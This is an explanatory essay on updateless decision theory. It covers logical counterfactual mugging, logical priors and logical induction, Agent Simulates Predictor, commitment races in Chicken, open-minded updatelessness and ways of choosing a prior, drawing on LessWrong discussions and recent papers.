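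*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (cousin_it, 2012) uses the example of building a successor to argue why an agent would want to pay for the sake of an impossible branch. An AI has to write a program that will face this mugging. The AI can't calculate the digit, but the program will be able to. Making the program pay amounts to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. An AI that thinks the two equally likely will accept the bet, so it will write a program that pays despite having a proof that the digit is even.

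An AI that acts as it would want its successor to act needs a fixed "logical prior" over mathematical statements, so it must keep caring about worlds it has proved impossible. cousin_it found this startling and asked whether one should really accept bargains that help copies of oneself in worlds where 2 + 2 = 5.

*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) proposes that the agent inherit its logical prior from creators who couldn't calculate the digit. Such an agent would pay in the mugging, but would still calculate the digit if offered an ordinary bet on it.

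A commenter on the 2012 post thought the problem wasn't well defined. If the digit is odd, the agent can't verify that it is even, so there is no answer to what the agent would do after verifying that. Another idea in the comments was for Omega to compare proofs. From the false premise that the digit is even, one can prove both that the agent pays and that it doesn't, so Omega would believe whichever had the shorter proof. Someone then asked why an agent should lose the reward just because the digit was easy to calculate.

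### Can a logical prior supply the missing branch?

In 2014, cousin_it wrote that one-player trees weren't detailed enough to handle a logical coin. The commenter lackofcheese drew a tree for one. In this tree, chance makes the digit odd or even with probability ½ each, and the real and hypothetical requests for money share an information set. The best strategy is to pay, even after calculating the digit. In lackofcheese's view, anyone who accepts a logical prior faces the same problem as with an ordinary coin.

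cousin_it agreed that the diagram gave the right answer, but replied that it didn't explain what a logical prior was. One of the two worlds is contradictory. If the agent there calculates pi by a second method, does it get the same digit, or does the contradiction "blow up the calculator or something"? The question doesn't arise for a coin, because either outcome is consistent with everything else the agent knows.

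lackofcheese conceded that the logical prior was a big assumption, though an even split still seemed the only reasonable choice. The next suggestion in the exchange shows why the assumption matters. An agent could run a proof engine in isolation and have it connect the digit to as many other facts as possible. If the engine found a contradiction, the agent would conclude that it was in Omega's hypothetical and pay. Otherwise it would refuse.

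If this worked, the two requests would no longer share an information set. The agent would collect $10,000 in one branch and pay nothing in the other, for an expected payoff of $5,000 instead of $4,950. Whoever draws the tree must therefore already know what the agent could prove inside an impossible world. lackofcheese was right that the calculation stays the same once the tree exists, but cousin_it was asking how to get the tree.

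Researchers have since made some progress on assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, describes one approach, called logical induction, in which a market prices mathematical sentences as if they were stocks while a slow process of deduction reveals more theorems. The prices act as probabilities for statements not yet proved or disproved.

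These prices don't yet provide a good prior for updateless choice. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, point out that a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, because it hasn't had time to make them coherent. An updateless agent that used its earliest beliefs would therefore be relying on its worst ones. Its policy would also have to cover every later belief state, and describing one of those takes a far longer sentence than any the market has priced so far. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modification that deals with this size problem. Demski and colleagues conjecture that some further conditions would produce a workable theory.

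They use another mugging to show what they want from such a theory. Omega tosses a coin and asks for $10 if it lands heads. If it lands tails, Omega pays $100 if the agent would have paid after heads. The coin is biased, every bias is equally likely beforehand, and the agent sees some practice tosses. If Omega predicts what the agent would do after seeing those same tosses, the best policy is to estimate the bias and pay if the probability of heads is below 10/11. If Omega instead averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the best policy is to pay regardless of how the practice tosses land.

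An updateless agent therefore uses evidence in its decision when Omega's prediction also takes that evidence into account. Demski and colleagues would like the same to hold for calculations, so that an agent with poor early beliefs could usually act on its later, better ones. It isn't clear how to achieve this, partly because there is no settled account of what counts as an observation when an agent learns by thinking.

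For the case without logical uncertainty, they prove that an agent following UDT 1.1, the version that compares whole policies, never strictly prefers to modify itself, as long as its payoff depends only on its behavior. They find this theorem unsatisfying because the agent chooses everything in one calculation, which no realistic agent could do.

### A predictor that the agent can simulate

An agent can also be uncertain about the logical consequences of its own choice. In functional decision theory, a close relative of updateless decision theory, the agent supposes that its decision procedure gives some output, even if it is mathematically impossible for the procedure to give it. Schwarz asks why the agent can't instead suppose that it is the kind of agent who chooses that option, which is contingent. This would avoid some impossible suppositions, but wouldn't help with the digit of pi.

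Gary Drescher proposed Agent Simulates Predictor in 2010, and cousin_it presented it on LessWrong the following year. In this problem, the agent's reasoning about its own choice goes wrong. It is Newcomb's problem with a predictor that has less computing power than the agent. The predictor can't simulate the agent, so it looks for a proof of what the agent will do. The agent can simulate the predictor and learn whether the opaque box contains the million. Whatever it learns, taking both boxes then yields $1,000 more. But if the predictor can prove that the agent reasons this way, it leaves the opaque box empty. The agent then gets $1,000, while a simpler program that always takes one box gets $1,000,000.

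An updateless agent that evaluates actions by searching for proofs can make this mistake. It proves that taking both boxes yields $1,000 and that taking one box yields nothing. Both statements are true, but the second is true only because the agent doesn't take one box. In logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* considers a possible defence of taking both boxes. The agent's formal system can't prove that the predictor's formal system is consistent, so perhaps the agent has no good reason to trust the predictor's system.

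cousin_it said that the tree model couldn't capture this problem at all, because logical uncertainty is the whole point of it. A tree can represent a prediction as a chance move or as a simulated choice. This prediction is neither, since the predictor never runs the agent and the agent can calculate the result for itself. Trees also leave out the time a player spends thinking, and here it matters whether the agent settles its policy before or after it calculates the prediction.

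lackofcheese drew a tree for this problem too, with one information set for each prediction the agent might find. The predictor's response is clear if the agent always does the same thing. If the agent's choice depends on the prediction, the response depends on details of the proof search, so lackofcheese used two unknown probabilities, x and y.

| Agent's policy | Probability that the predictor expects one box | Expected payoff |
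|---|---|---|
| Always take one box | 1 | $1,000,000 |
| Always take both | 0 | $1,000 |
| Do what the predictor expects | x | $1,000 + $999,000x |
| Do the opposite | y | $1,001,000y |

Taking one box is best unless y is above 1,000/1,001. So an agent that chooses its policy before simulating the predictor has a good answer in nearly every case. cousin_it still wanted logical uncertainty "tackled head on, rather than kept unspecified behind diagrams", whereas this diagram hides it in x and y.

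lackofcheese also proposed making the predictor fill the box only if it finds a sufficiently short proof that the agent takes one box. cousin_it thought the proof-searching agent would still take both, for the same reason as before.

### When both agents want to decide first

Abram Demski has argued that updateless decision theory clearly makes sense for the problems cousin_it's model covers, which are one-player game trees without troublesome logical uncertainty. He thinks that where the model fails, the idea of updatelessness itself runs into trouble, including in games between agents with different goals.

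In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. If one goes straight and the other swerves, the first gets 1 and the second gets −1. If both swerve, each gets 0, and if they crash, each gets −10. An updateless driver can do well against an opponent who learns its policy and responds to it by adopting a policy of always going straight, because the opponent's best response is then to swerve. The market leader has the same advantage in Stackelberg's model.

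Two updateless drivers can't both have that advantage. Each wants to fix its policy first and have the other respond, but how the other responds is also a policy, which the other wants to fix first. Each would benefit from understanding its opponent better, but the opponent may commit in the meantime. This gives both a reason to decide early, with less information, and if both decide to go straight, they crash.

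Chicken has one equilibrium in which the first driver swerves and another in which the second does. Players might learn from experience which one they are in, but Demski points out that an agent acting only on its prior can't rely on that experience. Imagining many rounds of play doesn't solve the problem either, because repeated games have a great many equilibria, some of them very bad. An updateless agent can coordinate with itself because all its possible selves share a prior, but two separate agents aren't guaranteed to share one.

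This argument supports both sides of the dispute over originality. Updateless decision theory raises a real question about how agents should choose policies when other agents' policies respond to theirs. But the theory works best in one-player trees with a known prior, where game theorists already had the concept of the ex ante optimum. In other settings it runs into the problem of choosing among equilibria, which game theorists had also studied for decades.

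The question is less familiar when agents can read each other's programs. *Math for AI safety* says this area is almost entirely unexplored, and mentions matchups between particular programs whose outcomes researchers have conjectured but not proved. It also describes work by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, who ask whether people who let agents play a game for them can change the agents' options and incentives so that none of these people ends up worse off, without predicting how the agents will play. They have found examples where this is possible.

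### Learning which problem one faces

Martín Soto argued in 2024 that an updateless agent's success depends heavily on its prior. Such an agent decides in advance which later information its actions will depend on. In Chicken, an agent that responds to its opponent's move avoids a crash, but an opponent who foresees this can go straight. If the agent ignores the opponent's move, it avoids being exploited but risks a crash.

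According to Soto, no rule makes this trade-off correctly for every prior. Two agents that both start by thinking most opponents are timid may both commit to going straight. Learning everything first and then deciding what to use doesn't help, because that decision would depend on what the agent had learned. Soto therefore doubts that making AI systems updateless would greatly improve how they bargain with each other.

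A lone agent's prior can also cause trouble. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) describes a case in which Omega asks for $100 every week because of a single coin toss, and would have paid $10,000 every week if the coin had landed the other way. Paying forever is still the best policy under the original prior, but Demski expects many people to feel foolish by the hundredth week, especially if the coin is a digit of pi.

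Demski also imagines a prior that gives a probability of ½ to living in Lizard World instead of on Earth. The lizards richly reward agents whose policy is to update on evidence everywhere else. If the reward is large enough, an updateless agent on Earth refuses to pay Omega. The earlier example of No-mega, who rewards agents that refuse Omega, made a similar point about a single rival possibility, but Demski concludes more generally that an updateless agent pays in counterfactual mugging only if nothing else in its prior outweighs the mugging. A textbook problem comes with a suitable prior, but a real agent must learn which problem it faces, so it needs a broad prior, which will include many strange worlds.

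Demski considers letting the agent judge policies by the beliefs it held at some earlier date, with that date gradually moving forward. Such an agent could still pay when Omega tosses a new coin, but would eventually refuse to pay over the old one. Demski doesn't fully endorse this. In an imagined dialogue in the same essay, a critic objects that an agent that updates at all has a reason to turn itself into one that doesn't.

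### Possibilities the agent had not thought of

An agent may also discover a possibility that its prior left out. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and SMK, 2023) studies this in a version of Chicken where a predictor moves first, knowing what policy Alice will follow. A normal predictor swerves if Alice's policy is to go straight whatever the predictor does, and otherwise goes straight. A "crazy" predictor always goes straight.

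Let c be the probability that the predictor is crazy. With the payoffs above, Alice's expected payoff from always going straight is (1 − c) − 10c = 1 − 11c. If her policy is to swerve whenever the predictor goes straight, both kinds of predictor go straight and she gets −1. Always going straight is therefore the better policy only if c is below 2/11.

Suppose Alice has never thought of crazy predictors and plans to go straight. She sees the predictor go straight, and it occurs to her that the predictor might be crazy. An "open-mindedly updateless" agent asks what prior it should have had if it had thought of this at the outset, and follows the policy that is best under that prior. If Alice settles on c = ½, she swerves.

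| Alice's response | Against a normal predictor | Against a crazy predictor | Average by the revised prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep to the plan and go straight | 1 | −10 | −4.5 |
| Revise the plan and swerve | −1 | −1 | −1 |

A normal predictor can exploit this by going straight so that Alice will think of crazy predictors and swerve. If she were known to ignore new possibilities, a normal predictor would swerve and she would get 1. But she would then be following a policy that is worse by the prior she now thinks she should have had. Macé and colleagues conclude that an agent whose awareness grows can't in general have both ex ante optimality and protection from this kind of exploitation, and they prefer ex ante optimality.

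Daniel Kokotajlo, who had earlier written about races to commit, objected that the race would start again, with agents adopting crazy-looking strategies to change what others thought they should have believed. The reply was that Alice would have wanted to swerve anyway if she had known about crazy predictors from the start, so others can only make her aware of things she would have wanted to know. This is persuasive if her revised prior is sensible, but Macé and colleagues take the method for setting that prior as given.

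Macé and colleagues use a framework that game theorists had already developed for players who don't know the whole tree. As *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness* (2025) explains, a game in this framework has a forest of trees, one for each level of awareness. A player at a node in one tree may have an information set in a simpler tree that leaves out whatever the player is unaware of. Foo and Schipper extend Kuhn's theorem to these games.

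Game theory doesn't always assume that the players know the tree. But the modeller still has to write down the whole forest, and doing so doesn't determine what probability Alice should give to a branch she has just discovered.

### Choosing a prior

In *Geometric UDT*, Demski (2025) proposes a different way to choose the prior. In one example, an AI knows that people value either puppies or rainbows, thinks the two equally likely, and will soon find out which is true. Filling a world with puppies is worth 90 to people who value puppies, and filling one with rainbows is worth 100 to people who value rainbows. Under either hypothesis, people also care what the AI would do if the other were true.

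| Policy | Value if people want puppies | Value if people want rainbows | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 180 | 0 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 0 | 200 | 100 |
| Make what people turn out to want | 90 | 100 | 95 |

An updateless AI therefore makes rainbows even after learning that people want puppies. Demski suggests treating the hypotheses as parties to a bargain. Each must get at least the value it would get from an updating agent, and the AI maximises the product of their gains above that minimum. The minimum rules out always making rainbows, which would give the puppy hypothesis 0 instead of 90. The chosen policy still maximises expected value under some prior. Demski calls this prior "fair" to distinguish it from the AI's honest prior.

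A commenter replied that if people really care equally about both worlds, always making rainbows is the right answer. The method also has trouble when two hypotheses assign exactly opposite values to outcomes, because any gain under one is a loss under the other and the product of gains can't exceed zero. LessWrong's topic page, *Open-Minded Updatelessness* (2026), lists only three posts on this approach: the 2023 proposal and Demski's two essays.

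Another approach avoids relying on a single prior. The agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) compares whole policies by their performance in the worst of a set of environments, which can include Newcomb-like environments that respond to the policy itself. The agent updates its beliefs after each observation, so it isn't fully updateless, and it still needs a set of environments to start from.

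A prior might also supply the connections between an agent and its predictors, which a modeller otherwise has to specify by hand. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) studies the Solomonoff prior, which gives more weight to hypotheses that a shorter program can describe. It proves that this prior always links the agent's policy to its environment, so the prior can't be split into independent priors over the two. But which programs are short depends on the choice of universal computer. Demski also gives the Solomonoff prior as an example of a prior that takes many crazy worlds seriously.

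It also matters whose prior is used. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) argues that if a designer gives an agent its prior, that prior is part of the algorithm under evaluation, so it makes little sense to judge the agent's policy by it. The paper argues for using the beliefs of the designer or a third party instead. In cousin_it's 2012 argument, an AI also judges its successor's policy by its own beliefs. For a machine, this is a reason to prefer one point of view over another, but the designer still has to decide which worlds are possible and how likely each is.
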